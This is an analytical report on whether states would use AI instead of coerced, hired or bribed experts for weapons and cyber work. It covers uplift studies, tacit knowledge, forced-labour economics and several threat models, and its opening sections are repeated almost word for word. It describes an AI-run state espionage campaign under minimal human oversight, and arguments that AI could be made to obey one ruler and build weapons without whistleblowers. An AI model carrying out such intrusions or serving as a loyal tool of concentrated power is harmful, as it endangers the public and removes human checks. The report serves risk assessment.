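# Why states might use AI rather than coerced human experts for weapons and cyber work

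## What states need from experts and the ways to get it

Governments that want new weapons, or a way into another country's computers, depend on people with rare technical skills. They usually employ these people, but they can also hire them from abroad, bribe them or force them to work. Since about 2025, AI systems have also done part of the work. A government that already has a cheap and reliable source of expertise gains less from a new AI model, so the danger the model adds depends partly on how these options compare.

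This report covers two kinds of dangerous technical work. The first is designing and producing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The second is finding flaws in software and using them to break into systems, either to spy or to do damage. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which are still unknown to the people who could fix them. Weapons work ends in a physical object, so it involves laboratories, materials and people with practical training, while an intrusion can happen almost entirely on computers.

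A state-level actor is a government, or a group that works for one with its money or protection, or on its orders. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes states that hand operations to contractors, volunteers and other intermediaries so the states can plausibly deny involvement.

### Information, access and sustained work

A state may want information an expert already has, such as a design or a password. It may want access to a building or network, which an insider can provide. Or it may want months of skilled work.

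Threats work better for getting information or access than for getting sustained work. A person can give up a password in a minute, and whoever demanded it soon learns whether it is genuine. Letting someone into a network is also a single act with a visible result. But an engineer on a missile project makes hundreds of small judgements, many of which nobody else there can assess. A threatened engineer can work slowly, leave an error in place or withhold a good idea, so the state has to keep up both the threat and the monitoring for as long as the project lasts.

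The monitoring problem is the difficulty of telling whether work is sound when the person who ordered it knows less than the person doing it. It arises even when nobody is under threat. In 1948 the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter persuaded Argentina's president, Juan Perón, to pay for a fusion reactor on an island in Patagonia. Perón was not a physicist, and his purge of the universities had set him at odds with the Argentine scientists who might have checked the idea. On 24 March 1951 Perón announced that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy", according to *Proyecto Huemul*, by the international fusion project ITER. A technician had already warned that a tilted photographic plate might explain the key measurement, but Richter had refused to repeat the run. Outside investigators eventually reported against Richter, and the project ended in 1952. Physics Today's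 *End of a Project* (1953) carried an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all three hundred workers and arrested him. Although this was a civilian project with a willing, well-funded director, Perón took about four years to find out that it had produced nothing.

Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq kept its weapons scientists silent through fear but failed to get weapons from them. In an interview with the Arms Control Association, *Searching for the Truth About Iraq's WMD*, David Kay, who led the American-run search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, said Iraqi scientists admitted lying to United Nations inspectors because they did not believe the inspectors could protect them from the secret police. Kay also described a "vortex of total fraud and corruption", in which the regime paid for projects close to science fiction, such as schemes to detect and destroy stealth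 aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD (or lack thereof)* (2004) quotes his judgement that scientists had turned much of the weapons effort into "corrupt money-raising schemes", which deceived Saddam as well as foreign intelligence. The case is only a loose guide to what a captive would do, because fear was one cause among several (Kay also blamed sanctions, which had pushed the whole economy towards crime) and most of these scientists were salaried employees.

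Some of what a state wants from an expert is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. Even a willing expert cannot simply hand it over. For example, in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A likely reason is that videos show the hand movements involved.

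*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on scholars who treat tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes and who distinguish bodily tacit knowledge from communal tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. Communal knowledge is hard to obtain by kidnapping, because a state that seizes one member of a laboratory does not get the colleagues who share that knowledge.

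### Five routes

Most states begin by employing and training their own citizens. This takes years, but it builds an organisation as well as individual skill. Organisations at the top of Zhang's scale have a hundred or more members and can lose any one of them without losing what that person knew.

Hiring foreigners saves some of those years, as Iraq did under sanctions. Kay told the Arms Control Association that Russian scientists and engineers had come to Baghdad to help with missiles. He said they worked in a building that nobody had identified as part of the missile establishment and kept helping electronically after they went home. He doubted that Iraq could have built the long-range missiles it wanted by 2005 or 2006, even with their help.

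A state can also target people who already work somewhere useful. Bribery is paying a person to break a duty to an employer or country. Insider recruitment is the broader practice of winning over someone who already has access, whether through money, loyalty, grievance, flattery or pressure. Both are best suited to getting information and access, since a recruited insider normally has to keep doing their existing job. Some states also plant their own insiders. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability have used AI to hold down engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

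Coercion means getting work, information or access from a person by threat, detention or force. The target may be a foreigner or one of the state's own citizens. The line between coercion and ordinary employment is blurred, because an engineer in a police state may earn a decent salary and still be afraid to resign.

The newest route is to use AI. Jackson and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding, in November 2025, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations under human direction. If a state uses a commercial model, the developer may notice, as Anthropic did. A state can avoid this by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately. Secrecy is another attraction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.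 The paper is about small groups seizing power, but a government with a secret programme has the same worry about its staff.

### What AI adds, and for whom

Any estimate of the danger needs a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and what obstacles they face. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a single person or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves biological misuse by states to a separate analysis, and much of the public work on AI has the same gap. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Only Google DeepMind wrote of "well-resourced state actors", and only for cyber attacks.

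Uplift is how much a tool raises an actor's chance of success, or cuts its time and cost, compared with working without the tool. Researchers usually measure it with a trial in which one group can use an AI model and another cannot. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so on that measure the models of mid-2025 gave no detectable uplift. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. Developers have been vague about how much uplift should cause alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for making "material uplift" its threshold without defining "material".

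The baseline is the best route open to the actor without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly starts from what attackers can do with little or no AI. For software flaws, the baseline can be quite concrete. Meta's threshold, reproduced by Jackson and colleagues, is whether a model can find and exploit, for much less than the black-market price, flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more. Zhang warns that studies assuming different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". The laboratory trial's baseline was a novice with a search engine, whereas a government's baseline is whatever its own scientists, foreign hires and spies could manage.

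States start with very different levels of expertise. A rich country with thousands of specialists has little reason to force anyone to work, and AI would mostly help it work faster and produce more. A poor or isolated country may have plenty of people with a good theoretical education but hardly anyone with practical experience of weapons. Sanctions make foreign help slower and more expensive to get; Iraq had to buy much of its equipment through chains of middlemen. Both coercion and AI look more attractive to such a government, if only because its other options look worse.

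It is unsettled whether AI helps weaker actors most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some support to the second view. Its estimates, which came from human experts, showed the largest uplift for amateurs running phishing scams. For espionage by the most capable state institutions, the expected harm was lower with AI than without it. I would not rely heavily on this evidence for poor states, which are far from amateurs.

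## What states need from experts and the ways to get it

Governments that want to develop new weapons or break into another country's computers need people with rare technical skills. They usually employ these people, but they can also hire them from abroad, bribe them or force them to work. Since about 2025, AI systems have also done part of the work. The danger a new AI model adds depends partly on how it compares with these other options, because a government that already has a cheap and reliable source of expertise gains less from another one.

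States need experts for two kinds of dangerous technical work. One is designing and producing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The other is finding flaws in software and using them to break into systems, to spy or to do damage. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which are still unknown to the people who could fix them. Weapons work requires laboratories, materials and people with practical training because it produces a physical object, while an intrusion can happen almost entirely on computers.

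A state-level actor is a government, or a group that works for one with its money, protection or orders. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes states that hand operations to intermediaries so that the states can plausibly deny involvement.

### Information, access and sustained work

A state may want information an expert already holds, such as a design or a password. It may want access to a building or a network, which someone on the inside can provide. Or it may want months of skilled work.

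Threats are better for getting information or access than for getting sustained work. A person can give up a password quickly, and whoever demanded it can soon check whether it is genuine. Letting someone into a network is also a single act with a visible result. An engineer on a missile project, by contrast, makes hundreds of small judgements, many of which nobody else present can assess. Under threat, that engineer can work slowly, leave an error in place or withhold a good idea, so the state has to keep up the threat and watch the engineer for the whole project.

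The monitoring problem is the difficulty of telling whether work is sound when the person who ordered it knows less than the person doing it. It arises even when nobody is under threat. In 1948 the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter persuaded Argentina's president, Juan Perón, to pay for a fusion reactor on an island in Patagonia. Perón was not a physicist, and his purge of the universities had set him at odds with the Argentine scientists who might have checked the idea. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, he announced on 24 March 1951 that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy". A technician had already warned that a tilted photographic plate might explain the key measurement, and Richter had refused to repeat the run. Investigators eventually reported against him, and the project ended in 1952. Physics Today's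 *End of a Project* (1953) carried an unconfirmed report that all three hundred workers had lost their jobs and that Richter was under arrest. Richter was willing and well funded, and the project was civilian, but Perón still took about four years to find out that it had produced nothing.

Fear of Saddam Hussein's secret police kept Iraqi scientists silent, but it did not get the regime good work or weapons. David Kay led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion. In an Arms Control Association interview, *Searching for the Truth About Iraq's WMD*, he said that Iraqi scientists admitted lying to United Nations inspectors because they did not believe the inspectors could protect them from the secret police. He also described a "vortex of total fraud and corruption", in which the regime pursued projects close to science fiction, such as schemes to detect and destroy stealth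 aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD (or lack thereof)* (2004) quotes his judgement that much of the weapons effort had dissolved into "corrupt money-raising schemes", which deceived Saddam as well as American intelligence. Fear was only one of several causes, and Kay also blamed sanctions, which had pushed the economy towards crime. These scientists were also state employees, so the case is a loose guide to what a captive would do.

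Even a willing expert cannot simply hand over everything a state wants, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from colleagues and which written instructions do not convey. An example comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a working laboratory for eight weeks, half with AI models and the internet and half with the internet alone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the work by hand.

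Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws on scholars who treat tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. These scholars distinguish bodily tacit knowledge from communal tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. A state would find it hard to get communal knowledge by kidnapping one member of a laboratory, because the rest of the group would stay behind.

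### Five routes

Most states begin by employing and training their own citizens. This takes years, but it builds an organisation as well as individual skill. The top level of Zhang's scale of organisations covers those with a hundred or more members, which can lose any one person without losing what that person knew.

Hiring foreign experts saves some of those years. Iraq hired them while under sanctions. Kay told the Arms Control Association that Russian scientists and engineers had come to Baghdad to help with missiles. He said they worked in a building that nobody had identified as part of the missile establishment, and kept helping electronically after they went home. Even with their help, he doubted that Iraq could have built the long-range missiles it wanted by 2005 or 2006.

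A state can also bribe or recruit people who already work somewhere useful. Bribery is paying someone to break a duty to an employer or country. Insider recruitment is broader and means winning over someone who already has access, through money, loyalty, grievance, flattery or pressure. Both work best for getting information and access, since a recruited insider usually has to keep doing their regular job. Some states plant their own people as insiders. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability have used AI to hold down engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

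Coercion is getting work, information or access from a person by threat, detention or force. The target may be a foreigner or one of the state's own citizens. The line between coercion and ordinary employment is unclear, because an engineer in a police state may earn a decent salary and also be afraid to resign.

The newest way to get expertise is to use AI. Jackson and colleagues recount Anthropic's November 2025 finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations with minimal human oversight. If a state uses a commercial model, the developer may notice. The state can avoid this by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is concerned with small groups seizing power, points out that AI could develop weapons without human workers who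 might blow the whistle. A government with a secret programme also worries that its staff might expose it.

### What AI adds, and for whom

Any estimate of the danger needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what obstacles they face. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a single person or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves biological misuse by states to a separate analysis. AI developers have also mostly had smaller actors in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies, and only Google DeepMind explicitly mentioned "well-resourced state actors", in connection with cyber attacks.

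Uplift is how much a tool raises an actor's chance of success, or cuts the time or cost, compared with working without it. Researchers can measure it directly in a trial by giving one group the model and withholding it from another. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so on that measure the models of mid-2025 gave no detectable uplift. The AI group did better on one step, growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. How much uplift should cause alarm is a separate question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for using "material uplift" as its threshold without defining "material".

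The baseline is the best option the actor has without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly starts from what attackers can do with little or no AI. A baseline for software flaws can be quite concrete. Meta, in a threshold that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, asks whether a model can find and exploit flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more, and do so quickly or for much less than the black-market price. Zhang warns that when studies assume different attackers, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". In the laboratory trial, for example, the baseline was a novice with a search engine, whereas a government's baseline is whatever its own scientists, foreign hires and spies could manage.

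What a state can do without coercion or AI varies a great deal. A rich country with thousands of specialists has little reason to force anyone to work, and AI would mostly help it work faster and produce more. A poor or isolated country may have people with a good theoretical education but hardly anyone with practical experience of weapons. Sanctions make foreign help slower and more expensive to get. Iraq, for example, had to buy much of its equipment through chains of middlemen. Coercion and AI both look more attractive to such a government, if only because its other options look worse.

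Whether AI helps weaker actors most is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether it mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some support to the second view. It estimated the largest uplift for the least capable attackers, running phishing scams, while for espionage by the most capable institutions it estimated lower expected harm with AI than without it. But even a poor state is far more capable than an amateur running phishing scams, and the estimates date from December 2025, before Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking ability. The estimates are also hard to square with the Chinese espionage campaign, in which a state-sponsored group used AI even though China has plenty of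 hackers.

### Comparing the routes

Governments have police, prisons and secret services, and many use them freely. Yet the known cases of a state forcing an expert through months of weapons or cyber work are few. Some may never have come to light. Another possibility is that coercion is a bad bargain, and a rough formula shows how that could be so even though seizing a person costs little:

Cost per sound result = (acquiring + supervising + chance of exposure × loss if exposed) ÷ chance that the work is sound

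Acquiring is the cost of getting the expert or the tool. Supervising covers guards and the people who check the work. The loss if exposed might be sanctions, a diplomatic break or the end of the programme. Dividing by the success rate accounts for failures. If four attempts in ten succeed, the state pays for an average of two and a half attempts to get one good result.

The numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter.

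| | Coerced expert | Hired expert |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Supervising | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of exposure | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Loss if exposed | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the work is sound | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The cost per sound result is (0.1 + 1.0 + 0.2 × 5) ÷ 0.4 = 5.25 for the coerced expert and (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.05 × 5) ÷ 0.8 = 1.81 for the hired one. The coerced expert costs a tenth as much to acquire but nearly three times as much per sound result. Even if all of the coerced expert's work were sound, the cost per result would be 2.1, which is still higher than the hired expert's.

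If the state instead wants one piece of information that it can check at once, we can set supervision at 0.1 and the chance of a sound result at 0.9. With the other values unchanged, the figure for coercion drops to 1.33, most of which comes from the risk of exposure.

Isolation also changes the comparison. If a government is already under every possible sanction, exposure brings no further penalty. If it must also pay foreign experts double to come, hiring and coercion both come to 2.75 on these made-up figures. On those figures, the state most tempted to coerce has few friends left to lose and few experts willing to work for it. AI is cheap to acquire, so how it compares depends mainly on whether the state has anyone who can check its output.

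The formula is crude. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that a similar formula used in security planning, risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, is a heuristic whose terms do not vary independently. The terms here are linked too, since closer supervision should make sound work more likely, but more guards mean more people who might talk. Dividing by the chance of success also assumes that the state recognises a failure and tries again, which Perón did not do for a long time. The formula omits time, so a hired team that delivers in five years scores the same as one that delivers in one. It also omits scale. A second captive costs about as much as the first, while a second copy of an AI model costs little beyond the computers to run it. Finally, the formula has no term for moral limits. The government doing the calculation does not bear the harm to the person it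 coerces, and some governments would refuse to use coercion whatever the result.

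## Four views of what AI changes for states

AI could change almost any term in that formula. For example, it could make expertise cheaper to get, or raise the price of the few experts it cannot replace. Writers on AI and security disagree about which effect matters most, and four of their arguments bear on how a state would choose between AI and coerced experts. None of these writers set out to compare the two, so applying their arguments to that choice requires inference, which is safer in some cases than in others.

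### Rulers would need fewer willing people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society, and that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. An AI workforce might not have that reluctance. A ruler has to earn and keep a person's loyalty, but a developer could build AI to obey one person from the start.

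Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a similar worry. Magee, on The Health Care Blog, quotes his view that repression in today's autocracies is limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes his fear that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

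Applied to dangerous technical work, the argument runs:

1. A ruler who wants something dangerous done needs many people to do it, and those people can refuse, do it badly or expose it.
2. This limits what rulers attempt.
3. Advanced AI will be able to do these people's work, and its developers can make it obey one person or a small group.
4. Weapons and cyber programmes depend on willing people in much the same way that coups do.

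A ruler with AI that can do weapons and cyber work could run programmes that people would have refused to join, and would have less reason to hire or coerce experts.

Premise 4 extends Forethought's report, which is about seizing power. The report's closest scenario to a weapons programme is one in which someone secretly builds a private military force. Today that takes many people a long time, so others would notice and stop it. Forethought argues that once AI can do both mental and physical labour, it could design and manufacture the weapons with no other people involved.

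The argument about people refusing to take part is weaker for weapons programmes than for coups. A coup plotter asks people to break the law and betray the state, whereas a weapons programme is usually legal in its own country and can offer staff a salary, status and a patriotic reason to take part. Refusal is mainly a problem for programmes that staff would find abhorrent or that a leader wants to hide from the rest of the government.

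The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Forethought is describing AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, better than top human experts at weapons development and hacking and able to run robots that replace manual workers. It expects pressure to make AI follow the law, so it does not assume that AI will obey leaders automatically, but it thinks leaders could get their way in a crisis.

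A milder version of the argument requires much less of AI. Suppose that each member of a secret programme has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 staff, the chance of exposure is about 63% a year. With 100 staff, it is just under 10%. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but for any small risk per person, a smaller staff makes exposure less likely. AI that replaced nine workers in ten would therefore make the secret much easier to keep, although the ruler would still need a hundred willing people, each harder to replace than before.

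### Weaker actors gain most

AI companies and threat analysts have more often stressed how AI helps people with little expertise. When Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, it wrote that AI could now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, so "less experienced and resourced groups" could potentially mount large attacks too. Google reported the same month that an underground market in AI tools had made it easier for poorly resourced attackers to operate.

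ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) describes a case from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) in which criminals used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign in less than six hours, stealing thousands of login credentials. The title of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* compares such attackers with states. The comparison is about scale, though, and stealing many poorly guarded passwords is easier than getting into one well-defended network.

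The argument is:

1. How much uplift AI gives an actor depends on the actor's baseline.
2. States already employ skilled people or can hire them.
3. Criminals, small groups and lone attackers mostly cannot, and AI can now do much of that skilled work for them.
4. Extra expertise is worth less to an actor who already has plenty.

Therefore, AI adds more to the danger from weaker actors than to the danger from states.

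Premise 4 matters most, and the behaviour of states is evidence against any strong version of it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited. According to SiliconANGLE, Google found that an espionage group with alleged links to China had used its Gemini model to design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion. Google intervened while the group was still trying to build it. A group with plenty of skilled hackers would have little reason to try this if more expertise were no use to it. It may have more targets than its hackers can attack.

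In biosecurity, GovAI chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. One of its scenarios assumes that AI doubles the share of people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could synthesise a virus, from 20% to 40%, and raises the share among people whose highest qualification is a STEM bachelor's degree from 1% to 11%. These figures are modelling assumptions that nobody has measured, but they show that the choice of measure affects which group gains more. The graduates' chances rise elevenfold, while the biologists gain twice as many percentage points. In total, AI would add more capable people among the graduates, because there are about 20 million of them and only 150,000 of the biologists. AI can make many individuals capable in this way, but it cannot do the same for states because there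 are so few of them.

GovAI left states out of its analysis without calling the danger from them small, and wrote that AI's effect on rogue states' biological weapons programmes deserves investigation. It suggested treating its estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk, because it focused on how known skills might spread and largely left out what AI might do for the most skilled.

Premise 2 also holds better for some states than for others. GovAI cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on its biological weapons programme, Iraq $80 million and South Africa $30 million. It puts the weapons spending of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, at about $60 million. The sums may not be in the same year's dollars, but they suggest that a small state programme's budget can be closer to a rich cult's than to a superpower's. In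 March 2025 the AI developer Anthropic added to its safety policy a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Organisation, practical skill and materials are the limits

Since the 1980s, people have warned that each new biological technology would let untrained people make weapons, a claim scholars call the "de-skilling" narrative. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who warn about AI are repeating an old mistake by treating access to information as skill. Much of the article concerns lone actors and small groups, but some of its main evidence comes from state programmes.

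Extended to captives, the argument is:

1. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill, and much of that skill belongs to teams and organisations, so no one person has all of it.
2. The work has many stages, each with its own skills, materials and equipment, and somebody has to make them fit together at a particular site.
3. Written instructions do not supply this skill, whether they come from a scientist or from AI, and people who lack it cannot tell good advice from bad.
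4. A captured expert brings personal skill and leaves the team behind.

Therefore, neither a captive nor a chatbot gives a state the things it is most likely to lack.

Premise 4 follows fairly directly from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a team's communal knowledge tends to disappear when its members separate, although the article does not discuss captives. A state that seized a whole team might avoid this problem, but at a much greater risk of exposure.

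The argument depends mostly on premise 3. One piece of evidence for it comes from a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, where staff had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but still took five years to produce it and needed on-site help from its designers. This also suggests that effective help comes from a group of experienced colleagues who work on site and want the project to succeed. A government could hire such a group if it could find one, but getting the same help by force would be much harder.

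A government with trained biologists is better placed to use AI than a lone attacker without such training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that experts can better interpret what AI tells them, and that AI may help them work out why an experiment went wrong, although they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. But she argues that most covert programmes start with little or no relevant expertise, and that the need to avoid detection leads them to organise work in ways that hinder learning. Even in a country with many biologists, a secret state programme may therefore struggle to use AI well.

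If the argument is right, governments should concentrate on making programmes hard to assemble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends export controls, which force a covert programme to buy equipment and materials from several sources. These may not work well together, so the staff have to do more research to make them compatible. Inspections can help even when they catch nobody, because the threat of one can lead a programme to stop work or move its equipment, as the history of Iraq and the Soviet Union suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulating new technologies as a first response, and wants any rules on AI to be based on observing what scientists can do with it.

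None of this applies easily to cyber operations. An intrusion doesn't require pathogens or a production plant, and a hacker can often find out within minutes whether a piece of code works. Hacking teams surely have shared knowledge too, but the history of anthrax production is poor evidence of how much that knowledge matters to them.

### AI makes some people more valuable

*Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) lists five things that AI progress depends on: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that the United States protects all of them except talent. To show how much a few people matter, he cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and notes that only about 200 researchers led the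 work at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company.

The argument is:

1. Progress in AI depends on a small number of people who are hard to replace.
2. AI gives states military and economic power.
3. When a few scientists matter that much, states use force against them as well as offering them money.

Therefore, pressure on AI experts will grow, and governments should protect them.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Frazier supports it with a count by the scholars Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who found that more than 100 nuclear scientists have been captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944. The article appeared just after Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But nearly all the cases it describes are killings or plans to kill, meant to stop a rival's programme rather than to get work out of the scientists. Some of the captures in the count may have had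 a different purpose, but Frazier gives no example of a state that seized an expert and made them build something.

An expert's value does not automatically lead to coercion either, because sought-after experts also get better offers. In the earlier comparison of a coerced expert with a hired one, which used invented figures, the cost of acquiring the hired expert would have to rise from 1.0 to 3.75 before coercion became cheaper. Bonuses of $100 million could make coercion cheaper for a poor government trying to recruit the same people, but a rich government could pay them.

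Frazier's main proposal is a voluntary programme loosely based on American witness protection. It might help an expert in a remote area move to a city with more police, although gathering experts in a few places would make them easier to find. The government could also subsidise AI companies that protect their staff. As a smaller step, companies could tell the FBI and other agencies about senior employees' trips abroad and any worrying messages they receive. Frazier also wants clearer international law on whether AI experts who do some military work count as civilians. Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 per person a year, and protecting people who refuse to stay anonymous would cost more.

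Such a protection programme would work only if experts trusted the officials running it. Frazier cites the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov as a warning that an expert's own government can be the greater threat. The Soviet government had begun keeping a file on him by 1929, and its officials seized him in 1940. His case is more relevant to coercion than the assassinations are, because a government can detain its own citizens much more easily than it can kidnap foreigners, and no protection programme in Washington would help those citizens.

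Frazier writes about people who build AI. AI would also make a missile engineer or a hacker more valuable to a government if it helped them get more done, but less valuable if it could do their whole job.

### Which views can be true together

Some of these arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of work or different years. AI may already let a government run more intrusions with fewer hackers, while a biological weapons programme still depends on an experienced team. In that case, Forethought's argument would apply to cyber operations first, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's would hold for weapons as long as people do the laboratory work. The two arguments would conflict only if machines came to do that work too.

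The claim that weaker actors gain most from AI fits the evidence from cyber crime reasonably well, but in biology it conflicts with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. If judging AI's advice takes expertise, AI should help most where there is already some skill. Governments, unlike lone attackers, can put whole teams of trained biologists on a project. The argument therefore gives some reason to worry more about states using AI, although it began as a reason to worry less about terrorists using it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not draw that conclusion, and the difficulties of secret programmes weaken it.

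Frazier's argument is compatible with the importance of teams if states pressure experts in order to stop their work. Breaking up a team can destroy knowledge that no single member could have handed over, so a state may find it easier to deprive a rival of expertise than to acquire it. This would explain why assassinations feature so heavily in Frazier's history.

Forethought expects that AI will eventually be able to develop better AI without human researchers. A rival would then gain little by threatening those researchers and would do better to steal the models, so Frazier's argument would no longer apply. Until then, both arguments can hold, because a project that needs fewer people depends more on each one who remains.

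### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How good is coerced work? If threats can produce work nearly as good as a willing expert's, rulers never needed willing experts as much as Forethought's argument implies, and AI frees them from less. If coerced work is poor, AI could give them something that force could not.

2. How cheaply can a state get willing experts? The harder they are to hire, the more a state gains from even mediocre AI.

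3. How much expert work can AI do, and which parts? Replacing nine tenths of a team has different effects depending on whether the last tenth is routine or is the part that only experienced people can do. The answer may differ between hacking and weapons, and it changes as models improve.

4. Is AI easier to control and hide than people are? It does not defect or confide in a friend. But a commercial developer can watch how customers use its models, and a government that did not build a model may worry that someone has given it hidden loyalties.

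5. What does the rarity of known coercion show? If states rarely coerce experts because they have enough willing ones, there is not much of a gap for AI to fill. If they rarely do it because it works badly, some states may have gone without expertise they wanted, and AI could now supply part of it. And if most cases have simply stayed secret, coercion may be a more useful option than the record suggests, and AI would add less for the states that already use it.

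## How well coerced experts work

Economists who study forced labour have mostly studied slaves and serfs, few of whom did work like designing a missile. This research is still useful here because slave owners had much the same problem as a government with a captive engineer. They could make people turn up, but then had to get good work out of people who probably hated them.

### Effort and care

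*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) divides jobs by how much they depend on effort and how much on care. Carrying ore mostly takes effort, while tending vines takes care, since a clumsy or resentful worker can ruin plants that took years to grow. Threats of pain can make people carry more ore, but they do not make people careful. According to Dari-Mattiacci's summary in *Slavery and Freedom*, this is because the prospect of pain makes people anxious, and anxious people are careless. Fenoaltea also cited psychological research in which anger improved performance at physical tasks but not at mental ones.

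The distinction helps explain who did which jobs. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Fenoaltea thought the owners of Roman vine and olive estates might do better to hire outside gangs for the heavy digging, because driving their own slaves with pain would lose them the goodwill they needed from those slaves later.

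Designing a weapon or finding a software flaw depends almost entirely on care, so on this account threats should work badly. Dari-Mattiacci reaches a similar conclusion with an argument about information. Threats that work are cheaper than rewards, because the master rarely has to carry them out but must pay a reward every time the worker earns one. But this holds only if he can tell whether the worker tried. If he often guesses wrong, he has to threaten something worse to compensate, and he ends up punishing people who did try, which damages his own investment if he has paid to train them.

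The more often a master misjudges whether a worker tried, the harsher the punishment has to be to make trying worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worker dislikes trying hard as much as 1 unit of punishment, and the master misjudges him a fraction e of the time. The master then punishes him with probability e if he tried and 1 − e if he shirked. The punishment has to be at least 1 ÷ (1 − 2e) units, which is 1.11 units with a 5% error rate and 5 units with a 40% error rate.

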